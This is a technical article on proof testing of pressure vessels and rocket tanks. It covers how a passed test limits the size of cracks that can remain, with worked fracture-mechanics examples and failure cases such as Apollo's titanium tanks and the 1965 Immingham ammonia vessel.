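A gas bottle failure had already destroyed a Starship upper stage in June 2025, while SpaceX was preparing for an engine test. Astronomy's *SpaceX dissects Starship issues ahead of Flight 10* reports that the company blamed "undetectable or under screened" damage to the bottle. If a bottle also destroyed Booster 18, then the gas test did reveal a serious defect, but the whole booster was lost.

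### What the lower factor gives up

Lowering the test factor reduces the stored energy only a little. If the 10 MPa in the example vessel corresponds to a factor of 1.3, a factor of 1.1 needs about 8.5 MPa, which reduces the energy in the air by 17% and the PCC-2 distance from 70 to 66 metres. The lower factor makes the test safer mainly because the vessel is less likely to break, but cracks that would have broken it at the higher pressure then go into service.

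The table shows the effect for the common 70 ksi steel from the previous section, again assuming a toughness of 45 MPa√m. The last column uses the same fatigue formula as before, with values scaled so that the pre-1999 water test equals 100.

| Test | Factor | Test stress | Screened crack | Room for growth | Guaranteed cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, before 1999 | 1.5 | 26.25 ksi | 20 mm | 25 mm | 100 |
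| Gas, before 1999 | 1.25 | 21.9 ksi | 28 mm | 16 mm | 50 |
| Water, since 1999 | 1.3 | 26.0 ksi | 20 mm | 14 mm | 46 |
| Gas, since 1999 | 1.1 | 22.0 ksi | 28 mm | 6 mm | 15 |

A crack between 20 and 28 mm deep would break this vessel in a water test but not in a gas test. As with water, the 1999 change raised the working stress but left the test stress almost the same. Before the change, a gas test guaranteed half as many cycles as a water test, and now it guarantees a third as many. The comparison matters less for tough steel, because surviving either test may not limit how deep a crack within the wall could be.

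The required weld checks make up for some of this. PCC-2 goes further in its advice on very large systems, where the stored energy is above 271 MJ and blast barriers are not feasible. In one of its examples, the parts of a stainless steel piping system passed water tests in the workshop, and only four welds remained to be made on site. If ultrasound or X-rays show no unacceptable flaws in those four welds before the test, the risk of a full gas test may be acceptable. For welds like these, most of the evidence about cracks comes from the inspection, and the gas test mainly checks for leaks and gross mistakes.

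## Rocket and spacecraft tanks: turning a passed test into a guaranteed life

In many ordinary vessels, the steel is so tough that passing a proof test puts no useful limit on how deep a crack could be. To save weight, designers of rocket tanks use very strong metals at high stress, and these metals tend to be more brittle. A crack less than a millimetre deep can burst such a tank. A proof test is good at exposing these cracks, and engineers at Boeing worked out how to calculate the number of days or loading cycles that a tank is guaranteed to last after passing.

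### From broken motor cases to a crack inspection

The method grew out of repeated missile launch failures at Cape Canaveral, according to AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*. Tanks and motor cases, the shells that hold a rocket's solid fuel, were also breaking on the ground. In 1965 a steel motor case 260 inches (6.6 metres) across broke during a test at less than half the design yield stress (Guy, Mershon and Snyder, 1971, *The Use of Linear Elastic Fracture Mechanics in Viking Pressure Vessel Design*). Investigators traced the break to a small internal flaw beside a repair weld.

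Tiffany and Lorenz (1964), working at Boeing, noted in *An Investigation of Low-Cycle Fatigue Failures Using Applied Fracture Mechanics* that when high-strength vessels failed after few load cycles, the break always began at a flaw, notch or similar defect. To find out whether they could predict the life of a whole tank from tests on small cracked specimens, they put artificial flaws of known size into six steel tanks, each 17 inches across, then burst two and loaded the other four repeatedly. They concluded that the specimen data applied to the tanks.

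Their report gives the largest crack that can survive the test as 1/f² of the critical size, where f is the test factor. They called the remaining 1 − 1/f² the "flaw growth potential", meaning the room a crack has to grow before it becomes critical. This fraction is the same in the welds as in the plate even if their toughness differs, but the room in inches is then different.

Tiffany and Masters (1965), in *Applied Fracture Mechanics*, presented the proof test as a way to find the largest flaw a vessel could contain. A designer can also work backwards from the life the vessel needs, by finding the largest crack that would take that long to grow to failure and choosing a test pressure at which any larger crack would break the vessel. By 1970, NASA had included this approach in its design criteria for space vehicles, in Tiffany (1970), *Fracture control of metallic pressure vessels*.

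### A worked example: two years from one test

AFGROW's *Examples*, from the US Air Force's handbook on damage-tolerant design, applies the backward calculation to a steel vessel with an outside diameter of 40 inches and a wall 0.4 inch (10 mm) thick. The working pressure is 2,000 psi, which produces a hoop stress of 100 ksi. The owner plans to check the vessel once a year, using only a proof test. The handbook applies a safety factor of two on life, so each test has to guarantee two years of life.

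The assumed crack is a half-circle on the surface, running lengthwise. For this shape

K = 0.713 × stress × √(π × depth)

The toughness is 90 ksi√in, or about 99 MPa√m.

The calculation starts with the depth at which the vessel fails. At the working stress, K would reach 90 at a crack depth of 0.51 inch, which is more than the wall thickness of 0.4 inch. K is only 80 when the crack reaches the far side of the wall, but the crack then becomes an open slot 0.8 inch long with a K of about 112, so the vessel bursts instead of leaking. Its life therefore ends at a crack depth of 0.4 inch.

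The next step is to calculate how fast the crack grows. The pressure rises and falls five times a day and drops to a quarter of its maximum each time, so ΔK is three quarters of the highest K. Fatigue acts throughout, but stress corrosion adds to it only when K exceeds 65 ksi√in, and only during the half of each day that the vessel spends at full pressure. The handbook adds the two rates and works through the wall in steps. The table gives growth in thousandths of an inch per day.

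| Crack depth (inches) | K (ksi√in) | Growth by fatigue | Growth by stress corrosion | Days left at start of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.189 to 0.225 | 55 to 60 | 0.11 | 0 | 861 |
| 0.225 to 0.264 | 60 to 65 | 0.15 | 0 | 542 |
| 0.264 to 0.307 | 65 to 70 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 275 |
| 0.307 to 0.352 | 70 to 75 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 160 |
| 0.352 to 0.400 | 75 to 80 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 70 |

The last three steps take 275 days. With fatigue alone they would take about 610.

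Two years is 730 days, which falls in the top row, at a depth of about 0.20 inch. The test must therefore break any vessel with a deeper crack. Putting 0.20 inch and the toughness of 90 into the formula for K gives a test stress of 159 ksi, or about 80% of the yield strength. The test pressure is about 3,180 psi and the test factor is 1.59.

The same table gives the guaranteed life after a weaker test. At a factor of 1.5, the screened crack is 0.225 inch deep and the vessel has about 18 months (540 days) left. At 1.3, the crack is 0.30 inch deep and the time left is about six months (180 days). With the handbook's margin of two, the owner would have to test again after nine months in the first case and three months in the second. The life at 1.3 is so short partly because a 0.30-inch crack already has a K of 69 at working pressure, so stress corrosion acts on it from the first day of service.

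### Why high toughness is the cautious assumption in the test

An analyst has to use the highest plausible toughness to calculate the largest crack that could have survived the test, because a tank made of tougher metal could have passed with a larger crack.

Suppose the metal around the crack had a toughness of 100 instead of 90. This is a modest difference. When Tiffany and Masters (1967), in *The Flaw Growth Characteristics of 6Al-4V Titanium*, measured the alloy used in Apollo's tanks, individual results differed from the averages by up to about 10% either way. In the handbook's vessel it would have a large effect:

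| Test factor | Screened crack, toughness 90 | Time to failure | Screened crack, toughness 100 | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 0.20 inch | 25 months | 0.25 inch | 13 months |
| 1.5 | 0.225 inch | 18 months | 0.28 inch | 8 months |
| 1.3 | 0.30 inch | 6 months | 0.37 inch | 6 weeks |

If the toughness is 11% higher, the guaranteed life falls by half at the highest test factor and by three quarters at the lowest. To guarantee two years again, the owner would have to raise the test factor to about 1.77, which would stress the wall to nearly 90% of its yield strength.

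For service, the cautious assumption is the lowest plausible toughness. If the crack grew into metal with a toughness of only 75, the vessel would burst when the crack was 0.352 inch deep, 70 days earlier. Assuming a toughness of 100 for the test and 75 for service leaves about 320 days after a test at 1.59, so the vessel could burst before its first annual retest.

American military guidance for aircraft structures requires an upper-bound toughness in the test calculation, but one is difficult to find. AFGROW notes that the standard military handbook of metal properties gave averages, scatter and extremes for fracture toughness, but without the statistical backing it had for properties such as yield strength. It suggests that the buyer and the maker agree on a statistical limit. Without such a limit, the multiplier of 1.3 that Goyal and colleagues recommend would cut the life after a test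 at 1.59 from 25 months to about three.

Tiffany and Masters seem to have held the opposite view at first. They argued in their 1967 report that local variations in toughness do not affect the result, because K in service can never exceed the toughness divided by the test factor. Guy and colleagues reason that if the metal in a badly made weld is unusually brittle, either the vessel breaks in the test or any crack in the weld is smaller than the calculated size.

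This holds for the ratio of K to toughness, as long as the crack stays in similar metal. It guarantees a life only if crack growth also depends on that ratio. Boeing plotted its data that way, but the handbook's growth laws depend on K itself. After a test at 1.59, K in service can be at most 57 if the toughness is 90, and at most 63 if the toughness is 100. The ratio is 63% in both cases, but the crack in the tougher metal is larger and grows faster.

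### Apollo's titanium tanks

Both growth laws in the example apply to a particular steel in a particular environment. During the Apollo programme, engineers found twice that the fluid in a tank can greatly affect crack growth.

Apollo spacecraft carried their propellants, including the oxidiser nitrogen tetroxide, in thin tanks of a titanium alloy. In early 1964 two main tanks held nitrogen tetroxide for 30 days at their maximum operating stress without failing, but in January 1965 a smaller tank failed in a similar test. *A Case History of Titanium Stress Corrosion in Nitrogen Tetroxide* (Johnson, Kappelt and Korb, 1966) describes what followed. Investigators first blamed contamination during manufacture, and the contractor, Bell, tested ten more tanks to confirm that the problem was isolated. One failed after 34 hours at 105°F (41°C), and three more burst within the next nine hours. Each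 failed tank had thousands of stress corrosion cracks, some of which went through the 0.017-inch (0.4 mm) wall.

Meanwhile another contractor, North American Aviation, tested more than 300 pieces of the alloy in tetroxide, and none failed because its tetroxide contained a trace of nitric oxide. This tetroxide looked green when cold, whereas the other supplies were yellow. Tetroxide made before June 1964 also contained a little nitric oxide, but manufacturers then added a purification step that removed it. The military specification did not require measuring nitric oxide, so the purer fluid still passed. Investigators then repeated the successful 1964 test on a main tank, using tetroxide without nitric oxide, and the tank failed in 51 hours.

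To remedy this, NASA bought tetroxide with 0.4 to 0.8% nitric oxide. A main tank passed a proof test after 30 days of exposure to the new fluid and survived 80 days in all. Before loading a spacecraft, NASA also tested samples from the flight supply on stressed, cracked pieces of the alloy (Johnson 1973, *Apollo Experience Report*).

A proof test before filling would probably not have caught the problem. One thin wall had thousands of cracks, so the tetroxide likely started most of them, and the proof-test argument covers only cracks that exist on the day of the test.

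The second surprise came from methanol, which engineers used in place of the toxic fuel when they checked the propulsion system on the ground. It had a similar density and viscosity and left no residue. According to Johnson, they had approved it after a literature search found no sign of trouble. Several spacecraft went through the check safely, but in 1966 two main fuel tanks failed under pressure while full of methanol, and one of them badly damaged the spacecraft's service module.

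Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (1967), in *Stress-Corrosion Cracking of Ti-6Al-4V Alloy in Methanol*, cut specimens from the remains of both tanks and hung weights on them in various fluids. The specimens in methanol broke quickly, while none broke in the other fluids, even in tests that lasted at least a hundred times as long. As little as 1% water in the methanol greatly slowed the attack. Methanol absorbs water from the air, which might be why earlier tanks had survived.

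The proof test for these tanks stressed the wall to 140 ksi, a third more than the maximum operating stress of 105 ksi. Tiffany and Masters calculated that a tank could pass with a crack 0.023 inch (0.6 mm) deep, and that a crack 0.032 inch deep would burst it at the operating stress. In methanol, a crack only 0.003 inch deep could grow until the tank burst. The proof test could not protect the tank from such a crack because it screened out only cracks deeper than 0.023 inch, about eight times as deep.

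The inverse-square relation is less accurate for thin walls. It puts the screened crack at 56% of the critical size, but the calculated figure is 72%, because K rises faster than the simple formula predicts as a crack nears the far side of the wall. The tank therefore bursts sooner, and the crack has less room to grow.

### The stress-corrosion threshold

For each combination of metal and fluid that Boeing tested, there seemed to be a value of K below which a crack did not grow under steady load. To find it, Tiffany and Masters held cracked specimens in the fluid under constant load, usually for a day or two, and tried lower and lower loads until a specimen neither broke nor showed crack growth. In methanol, a specimen loaded to 63% of its toughness broke in 2.2 hours, one at 49% broke in 2.8 hours, and one at about 22% showed no growth in 47 hours. They put the threshold at 24% of the toughness.

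The threshold leads to a simple rule for tanks that stay under steady pressure. After a test at factor f, K in service is at most the toughness divided by f. If this is below the threshold, no crack that survived the test can grow by stress corrosion. The test factor therefore has to be at least

f = toughness / threshold

| Metal and fluid | Threshold as a share of toughness | Test factor needed |
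|---|---|---|
| Titanium alloy in nitrogen tetroxide, room temperature | 83% | 1.2 |
| Titanium alloy in Apollo's fuel, 70°F | 82% | 1.2 |
| Steel in the handbook example | 72% | 1.4 |
| Titanium alloy in methanol | 24% | 4.2 |

Apollo's proof factor of 1.33 was enough for the tank's intended fuel. Tiffany and Masters estimated that operators could also fill and empty a tank about 170 times before fatigue grew the largest surviving crack to the threshold. No proof test could have worked for methanol, because the required factor of 4.2 means a wall stress of about 440 ksi, and the alloy breaks at about 170 ksi.

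A tank that survived exposure to methanol also lost its guarantee for every other fluid. Its survival showed only that its cracks were no deeper than 0.032 inch, the depth at which it would have burst. It needed either a new proof test or a lower operating pressure for the rest of its life.

Even the water in a hydrostatic test can make cracks grow when K is high, so Tiffany and Masters recommended keeping the time at proof pressure short. Johnson describes two steel motor cases that burst during their acceptance tests because water attacked tight weld cracks that inspectors could not detect. The fix was to test with hydraulic fluid and inspect the welds better.

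The designers of the Viking spacecraft, which had to hold their propellants under pressure all the way to Mars, built the threshold into the design of the tanks. If the test and the flight are at the same temperature, the rule that Guy and colleagues give comes to

operating stress = proof stress × (threshold / toughness) / safety tolerance

Apollo had used a safety tolerance of 1.0. Viking used 1.35 where a failure could endanger people, and 1.15 for tanks that would not reach full pressure until after launch. With a threshold at 83% of the toughness, Viking's tolerances correspond to test factors of 1.63 and 1.39. The lander's builder planned to test about 225 cracked specimens to measure toughness and thresholds, using the fluid the tanks would hold. Even within the safe range of compositions, raising the nitric oxide in the tetroxide from 0.32% to 0.63% could raise the threshold by 8%.

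### Objections to the worst-case argument

Engineers had used the method for three decades by 1994, when Chell and colleagues reviewed it for NASA. They doubted its value for ductile metals, where a simple, cheap inspection might give better protection. They also reported the puzzling finding that Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, had improved the survival of ductile parts in service by testing them through several load cycles.

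A more recent NASA study, *Proof Testing Aluminum and Titanium Thin-Walled Tubes for Aerospace Applications*, by Davis, McElroy and colleagues, simulated more than 400 combinations of tube, crack and pressure for each of two such alloys. Tubes with half-circle cracks failed when the whole section yielded, never by fracture. In the aluminium tubes, the failure pressure was almost the same whether the crack went 50% or 99% of the way through the wall, so passing the test would reveal very little about how deep such a crack was. The team still wanted to check these simulated results in the laboratory.

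Cracks in ductile metal can also grow during the test, as they did in the pipe experiment that Kiefner and Maxey describe. *Proof test criteria for thin walled pressure vessels* reports that cracks in aluminium sheet and welds grew significantly under rising load before the specimens failed, and that they grew more in the welds. A second paper with the same title warns that results vary considerably even under careful laboratory control.

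The calculated life also depends on the shape of the crack, which is unknown. The handbook assumes a half-circle. A long, shallow crack has a K of about 1.12 × stress × √(π × depth), so it reaches the same K at only 41% of the half-circle's depth. It grows just as fast at that K but has a much shorter distance to grow before the vessel bursts. With the handbook's growth rates, the largest long crack that could survive the test at 1.59 would burst the vessel after about 350 days, less than half the time calculated for the half-circle. Chell and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to repeat the calculation for a range of shapes and take the shortest life.

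Each of these precautions is reasonable, but together they can reduce the guaranteed life to almost nothing. An analyst who takes them all assumes that the vessel has the largest possible crack, in the worst shape, in the toughest metal, with more brittle metal just ahead of it. If one vessel in 100 had a crack close to the screened size, and one crack in 50 sat in unusually tough metal, only one vessel in 5,000 would have both. Chell and colleagues note that analysts often avoid the problem by using the same toughness for the test and for service. This is sound only if toughness varies little in the region where the crack will grow.

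They recommend calculating probabilities instead. The analyst estimates how often cracks of each size occur, how much the toughness and the loads vary, and how likely a tested vessel is to fail in service. These estimates also help in choosing the test pressure, since a higher pressure breaks more vessels in the test and leaves fewer to break later. The best pressure depends on the cost of each kind of failure. Passing the test then reduces the chance of failure in service but does not eliminate it.

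The worst-case calculation is still defensible because a probabilistic one requires data on how many cracks of each size manufacturing leaves behind, and for most vessels these data don't exist. Chell and colleagues accept that without them the worst-case approach is the only choice, and that it had worked well in the past apart from some unexpected failures. According to AFGROW, the US Air Force accepted the proof test partly because the inspection methods available to it could not reliably find cracks close to the critical size. Probabilities are more useful for a large fleet with good records, but for a single tank of brittle metal in a well-studied fluid, a firm upper limit on crack size is more useful than a probability based on guesses.

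### Retests and life factors

If one test can't guarantee a long enough life, the owner can test the vessel again. Suppose the handbook's vessel passes its first test with a crack just under 0.20 inch deep. A year later the crack is nearly 0.25 inch deep, and a second test breaks the vessel under controlled conditions, about 13 months before it would have burst in service. A vessel that passes the second test has no crack deeper than 0.20 inch, so it is guaranteed another two years.

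The US Air Force used this approach for the F-111, an aircraft with highly stressed steel wing fittings. Goyal and colleagues report that one had crashed in the late 1960s after only about 100 hours of operation. According to AFGROW, the Air Force proof tested the wings after every 1,000 flight hours, at −40°F to make the steel less tough. The US Navy also repeated a proof test on the hook that its A-7 aircraft used to catch the arresting cable on a carrier.

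The interval between tests is the guaranteed life divided by a life factor. The handbook uses a factor of 2, but Chell and colleagues report factors as high as 4 in the aerospace industry for parts whose fracture would be catastrophic. With a factor of 4, the owner of the handbook's vessel could keep the same test pressure and test every six months, or keep the yearly interval and use a test that guarantees four years of life. If the handbook's fatigue law also holds for smaller cracks, the four-year test would have to screen out cracks deeper than 0.14 inch. That requires a test factor of about 1.9, which would stress the wall to about 95% of yield.

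NASA still uses the factor of 4, but the starting crack size now usually comes from an inspection. Goyal and colleagues describe an analysis for some rotating engine parts that begins with the flaw size set by the inspection method. They regard the proof test of rotating parts as mainly a check on workmanship, because it rarely screens out flaws well enough. For the linings of engine thrust chambers, one accepted approach is to show that the largest allowed flaw stays stable over four times the service life. Davis and colleagues give NASA's minimum test pressure as 1.5 times the maximum design pressure when a proof test serves as evidence about flaws in pressurised hardware.

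## The Immingham ammonia vessel of 1965 and the temperature of the test

Ordinary pressure vessel steel is less tough when cold. In December 1965 a new ammonia vessel with walls 150 mm thick broke in cold water during its hydrostatic test, at slightly below its design pressure. Warmer water might have prevented the break, but it would also have made the test less likely to reveal cracks.

### From tough to brittle

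Engineers usually measure the effect of temperature with the Charpy test, in which a pendulum breaks a small notched bar and the tester records how much energy the bar absorbs. Warm steel absorbs a lot of energy because it stretches and tears, while cold steel absorbs little because it breaks by cleavage, in which the crack splits the metal's crystals along flat planes. The change happens over a range of temperatures, and engineers pick a point in that range as the transition temperature.

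Irvine (1970), an engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, explains in his lectures *Fracture* that this point is less definite than it sounds, because different tests on the same steel give different transition temperatures. One common measure is the nil-ductility temperature, the highest temperature at which a falling weight breaks a plate in two from a brittle weld bead. Irvine called the general idea of a transition temperature a "myth", because stress, crack size and stored energy matter at least as much.

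The Authority had tested this on large steel vessels with slits 6 to 24 inches long cut through their walls. The stress needed to break them rose steadily with temperature, with no sudden step. Well above the supposed transition temperature, vessels with long slits still failed at stresses below yield. Steel can withstand larger cracks when warm, but a large enough crack can still break it.

### How the vessel broke

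John Thompson of Wolverhampton was building the vessel for ICI's chemical plant at Immingham. *John Thompson pressure vessel*, a case history from TWI, the British welding institute, gives its weight as 167 tonnes and its inside diameter as 1.7 metres. The design pressure was 35 MPa at 120°C. The required test pressure was 48 MPa, 1.37 times the design pressure, and the test could be done at any temperature down to 7°C.

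A bolted joint kept leaking, so the workers had to raise the pressure several times. The air and water were below 10°C. When the pressure first reached 34 MPa, the vessel broke with "a kind of dull thud". Four large pieces flew off, and one of about 2 tonnes went through the workshop wall and landed 46 metres away. One person had a minor injury.

The break began at two small cracks beside the weld that joined a forged end to the shell. Welding can leave hydrogen in steel, and the hydrogen can crack hard metal as it cools. Keeping the joint warm after welding gives the hydrogen time to escape, but the heating stopped as soon as the weld was complete. The cracks formed about 15 mm below the outer surface, where the forging contained extra carbon and alloying elements.

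The maker then heated the joined parts in a furnace to soften the weld and relieve its residual stresses. The procedure required six hours at 620 to 660°C, and instruments hanging from the furnace roof monitored the temperature. Investigators later took measurements on similar parts and estimated that the weld had reached only 520 to 610°C. It stayed hard and kept some of its residual stress. At 7°C, Charpy bars of the weld metal absorbed 12 to 25 joules, whereas the specification required 38 joules at 20°C. The forging and the shell plate met their requirements, but they could not stop a crack that had already run through the whole weld.

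At a pressure of 34 MPa, the average hoop stress was 193 MPa. With a toughness of 45 MPa√m, as in the earlier examples, and a Y of 1, the critical crack size is 17 mm. If the weld also contained a locked-in tension equal to the hoop stress, K would double and the critical size would fall to about 4 mm. For a buried crack, the critical size is half the width, so a crack about 9 mm across could have broken a wall 150 mm thick.

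### Would it have failed in service?

The vessel broke at 97% of its design pressure. At the full design pressure, K from the pressure would have been only 3% higher, so a weld slightly tougher at 120°C than at 7°C would have held. This weld was very likely much tougher at 120°C. In that sense the test was harsher than normal operation, even though the pressure was lower.

The vessel would still have been dangerous whenever anyone raised the pressure before warming the steel, and it would then have contained gas. It was much better for the vessel to break in the test, when it held water, because gas stores far more energy at the same pressure. Assuming a volume of about 40 cubic metres, the water at 34 MPa stored about 10 MJ. By the PCC-2 formula, gas at that pressure would store roughly 2,700 MJ, equivalent to about 650 kg of TNT.

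The British Welding Research Association, which investigated the failure, recommended testing vessels above the transition temperature of their steel, which would make a break during the test less likely. But this vessel might have survived a warm test and gone to Immingham with the brittle weld and both cracks.

### The Cockenzie boiler drum

Five months later, on 6 May 1966, a boiler drum broke during a hydrostatic test at Cockenzie power station in Scotland. *Pressure Vessel Failures* (Theobald, 1984), a lecture by an Indian boiler inspector, describes the drum as 68 feet (21 metres) long, 164 tons in weight and made of a similar steel. The temperature was 44°F (7°C). At 3,980 psi (27 MPa), two lengthwise fractures, each 16 feet long, split one end of the drum.

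The electricity board's inquiry traced the break to a crack beside a nozzle, a short pipe connection welded into the drum. It concluded that the crack had probably formed during stress-relief heat treatment. Irvine's photograph of the crack shows a blackened surface, which is consistent with the crack already being open in the furnace. The inquiry recommended inspecting nozzle welds after all heat treatment was complete, preferably with ultrasound. Theobald adds that about 19 nozzle welds in other drums of the same steel needed repairs on site.

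Irvine counts five pressure cycles at Cockenzie and four at Immingham. Whether or not the cycles enlarged the cracks, surviving one pressurisation did not show that a vessel would survive the next at a higher pressure.

The drum's design pressure was 2,775 psi at 734°F (390°C), so it broke at 1.43 times that pressure. Ignoring locked-in stress, K at the design pressure would have been 70% of the cold toughness, so even at 7°C the drum could have carried its design pressure until the crack had roughly doubled in size. Unlike the Immingham vessel, it would not have broken without the extra pressure of the test.

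EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, analysed a boiler drum and found that the most significant threat was a cold hydrostatic test at 1.5 times the rated pressure. During such a test, a crack through the wall only 2.5 inches (64 mm) long could cause brittle fracture. Cracks can also develop in use. EPRI estimated the fatigue life of one nozzle at 6,240 start-ups and shutdowns by the ASME design curve, but at only 395 after allowing for corrosion.

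Failures like these were rare. A British survey from the late 1960s, which Theobald cites, covered 12,700 vessels and found ten failures before service, three of them catastrophic. It also found seven catastrophic failures in about 100,300 vessel-years of operation. On these figures, a vessel was about as likely to fail catastrophically before it entered service as during three and a half years of use.

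### When the test is warmer than service

Unequal toughness changes the basic relation. With r for the toughness in the test divided by that in service, and f for the test stress divided by the service stress, it becomes

screened size / critical size = (r / f)²

For the test to guarantee any room for crack growth, r must be less than f.

The example vessel in the first section had a critical crack size of 29 mm at a toughness of 45 MPa√m. Suppose that is its toughness when cold, and the maker tests it at 1.5 times the working pressure in warm water that doubles the toughness. The vessel could then pass with a crack up to 51 mm deep. With a 40 mm crack, it would pass the test but break the first time it reached working pressure in the cold. Passing therefore doesn't show that the vessel is safe in cold service. To show that, the test pressure would have to be more than twice the working pressure,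 which would probably stretch the steel permanently.

The owner can avoid this problem by limiting the pressure while the steel is cold. If the operators never exceed half the working pressure until the vessel is warm, the test stress is three times the highest cold stress. The largest crack that could survive the test is then (2/3)², or 44%, of the critical size in the cold vessel. Provided the operators follow the rule, this guarantee is as good as that of an ordinary test at 1.5 times working pressure.

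The relation depends on whether comparing K with toughness reliably predicts when brittle steel breaks. TWI's *Robert Jenkins pressure vessel* describes a failure in which investigators checked this. They found an old crack 115 mm long that went about halfway through a 28 mm wall. The K they calculated for it was close to the toughness they measured at 12°C.

A warm overload can also make a cracked vessel more resistant to brittle fracture when it is later cold (Bell, 1997, *TWI Industrial Member Report Summary 599/1997*).

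### A vessel that passed and broke in the cold

On 19 March 1970 several heat exchangers failed at the Typpi Oy ammonia plant in Oulu, Finland. The plant had restarted after a two-week shutdown and had been at process pressure for about an hour. The air was at −3°C, and the process gas entered the coolers at 10°C and left at 3°C. The heavy forged end chambers of two coolers shattered, throwing pieces up to 250 metres. The pressure was 230 bar (23 MPa), 58% of the pressure the coolers had survived in their hydrostatic test, according to TWI.

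This gives a ratio of test to service stress of 1.72. If the toughness had stayed the same, the largest crack that could have survived the test would have been 34% of the critical size. To cause the failure, that crack would have had to triple, or the toughness would have had to fall by 42%. A combination of the two would also have been enough, such as the crack growing by half and the toughness falling by 29%.

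TWI's account points to a combination of crack growth and brittle steel. The chamber that broke first had a small crack from its heat treatment. Stress corrosion enlarged it during the year between the test and the start of service, and hydrogen from the process made the steel more brittle. The steel was already poor. Its nil-ductility temperature was 20°C, so it was in its brittle range on the day it broke. Charpy bars from the chamber absorbed an average of 12 joules at 0°C, although the certificates showed 80 to 180. For the certificates, the maker had tested a separate ring of the steel, which cooled much faster during heat treatment than the massive chamber did.

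Cold weather was therefore only part of the cause. The case shows that toughness can fall after a test for other reasons, as it also does when radiation embrittles the steel of a reactor vessel.

A leak can also chill a vessel below the lowest temperature its owner expected. Benac, Cherolis and Wood (2016), in *Managing Cold Temperature and Brittle Fracture Hazards in Pressure Vessels*, describe an ammonia tank in South Africa that normally operated at about ambient temperature. Escaping ammonia apparently cooled the steel around a leak, and a 4-foot piece of the tank's end blew out. The steel's transition temperature was above ambient, so the steel may have been brittle even before the leak.

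### How warm should the water be?

Many brittle failures of the 1960s happened during hydrostatic tests. In one case that Benac and colleagues describe, workers filled a thick-walled separator with water and stopped at nightfall. The steel cooled overnight, and the vessel cracked when they raised the pressure again in the morning. TWI's *Fawley crude oil storage tank* describes an earlier failure, in which an oil tank collapsed in 1952 during a test with water at 4°C. The break started at a small defect near a repair weld.

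The ASME code now guards against this. Since 1987 it has used a minimum design metal temperature, the lowest temperature at which a vessel may carry its full design pressure. This minimum depends on the type of steel and the wall thickness. Benac and colleagues report that the code's precautions for a hydrostatic test include keeping the metal at least 30°F (17°C) above the minimum and the vessel and water at the same temperature. Some other codes call for a test temperature above 60°F (16°C).

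The extra 17°C costs some of the evidence, and a standard toughness curve gives an idea of how much. The American standard ASTM E1921 describes the median toughness of ordinary vessel steels, in MPa√m, as

toughness = 30 + 70 × e^(0.019 × (T − T₀))

T is the temperature in °C, and T₀ is the reference temperature, at which specimens 25 mm thick have a median toughness of 100 MPa√m. The table applies the curve to a vessel whose lowest service temperature is T₀.

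| Test water warmer than service by | Toughness ratio r | Screened / critical size, factor 1.5 | Screened / critical size, factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 1.00 | 44% | 59% |
| 10°C | 1.15 | 58% | 78% |
| 17°C | 1.26 | 71% | 94% |
| 30°C | 1.54 | 105% | 140% |
| 50°C | 2.11 | 198% | 263% |

At the ASME factor of 1.3, the 17°C margin leaves almost no room for crack growth, while the old factor of 1.5 would still leave 29%. A more brittle steel loses less of this room because its toughness curve is flatter at low temperatures. If the coldest service is 50°C below T₀, the largest crack that could survive a test at 1.3 is 82% of the critical size. These figures matter mainly for thick walls, since the calculated crack depth in steel this tough may exceed the thickness of a thin wall.

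A failure described by Pense (1988), in *Failure Avoidance in Welded Fabrication*, shows the kind of crack a warm test can miss. A maker had built a series of tanks for storing liquefied gas, 28 metres long with walls 21 mm thick, and had had no trouble with the earlier ones. The steel for one tank was unusually strong, and its transition temperature was about 20°C, compared with about −10°C for most earlier batches. Short repair welds near a nozzle left a hydrogen crack. The testers filled the tank with water from a sump, which was below 15°C and perhaps below 10°C, and left it at 1.6 times its working pressure. It broke during the night, when no one was there.

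Pense calls this a "good" failure because it hurt no one and the last check in the system had worked. If the water had been 17°C above the transition temperature, at 37°C, the tank might have passed. If it had then stood outdoors, it could have been colder on a winter night than it was in the test. It would have broken at its working pressure if its toughness had been 37% lower, if the crack had been 2.6 times as large, or if both had changed by smaller amounts. Cold water gives a fairer test of a tank like this. Warm water is safer for a vessel that is always hot before it comes under pressure, and the cracks missed by a warm test matter only in the cold.

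The appropriate test therefore depends on the lowest temperature at which the vessel will be under pressure. If the test has to be warmer than that, the owner needs other evidence about cracks or a limit on pressure at low temperature. Benac and colleagues recommend temperature controls or lower pressure for existing vessels that might get too cold, and they warn that normal inspection cannot identify the risk of brittle fracture.

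### Testing an aircraft cold on purpose

The US Air Force used cold in its regular proof tests of the F-111 to find smaller cracks. According to AFGROW, the tests bent the wings upwards at −40°F (−40°C) to load the lower surfaces of the inner wings and the fittings on which the wings pivoted. Forging defects in these parts could grow by fatigue, and inspectors using three methods had missed the crack that caused an early crash.

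If the cold lowers the steel's toughness by 20%, the largest crack that can survive a given load is 36% smaller. To get the same result at room temperature, the testers would have to raise the load by 25%, which might bend or damage other parts of the wing.

The method works only with metals that become more brittle when cold. According to AFGROW, temperature has almost no effect on the toughness of aluminium alloys, and the Air Force proof tested the aluminium wings of its B-52D bombers at ordinary temperatures.

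A cold test also has disadvantages. Chell and colleagues warn that it will break more parts, and that it may cause new cracks in a part that is much less ductile during the test than in service. For the F-111, the extra breakage was easier to accept because a wing that broke in a test building did not kill a crew. The test temperature was also not far outside the range the aircraft could meet in flight. Buntin's *Concept and conduct of proof test of F-111 production aircraft* describes a bomber built to fly at both high and low altitude, and air at high altitude can be as cold as −40°F.

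### NASA's old layered vessels

Brittle steel is still a problem at NASA, which stores high-pressure gas in vessels built from 3 to 32 layers of steel. NASA's *OSMA-Funded Research Provides Improved Methods for Fitness-For-Service Assessments of Ground-Based MLPVs* (2024) reports that roughly 360 of these vessels were made outside the ASME code. Many date from the 1950s and 1960s, and several of their steels could fail by cleavage at normal operating temperatures. Replacing all the vessels would cost too much. They supply wind tunnels, among other things, so their pressure rises and falls throughout the day, and any cracks can grow by fatigue.

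The minimum temperature on a vessel's nameplate may not be a safe guide. Shelton (2021), in *NASA Ground-Based Layered Pressure Vessels Materials Report*, explains that makers usually based it on the strength of the steel without considering brittle fracture. Some makers ran impact tests at −40°F, but on bars with a rounded, keyhole-shaped notch. These bars did not reveal the brittleness that had broken ships in the Second World War, and the code stopped accepting them in 1967.

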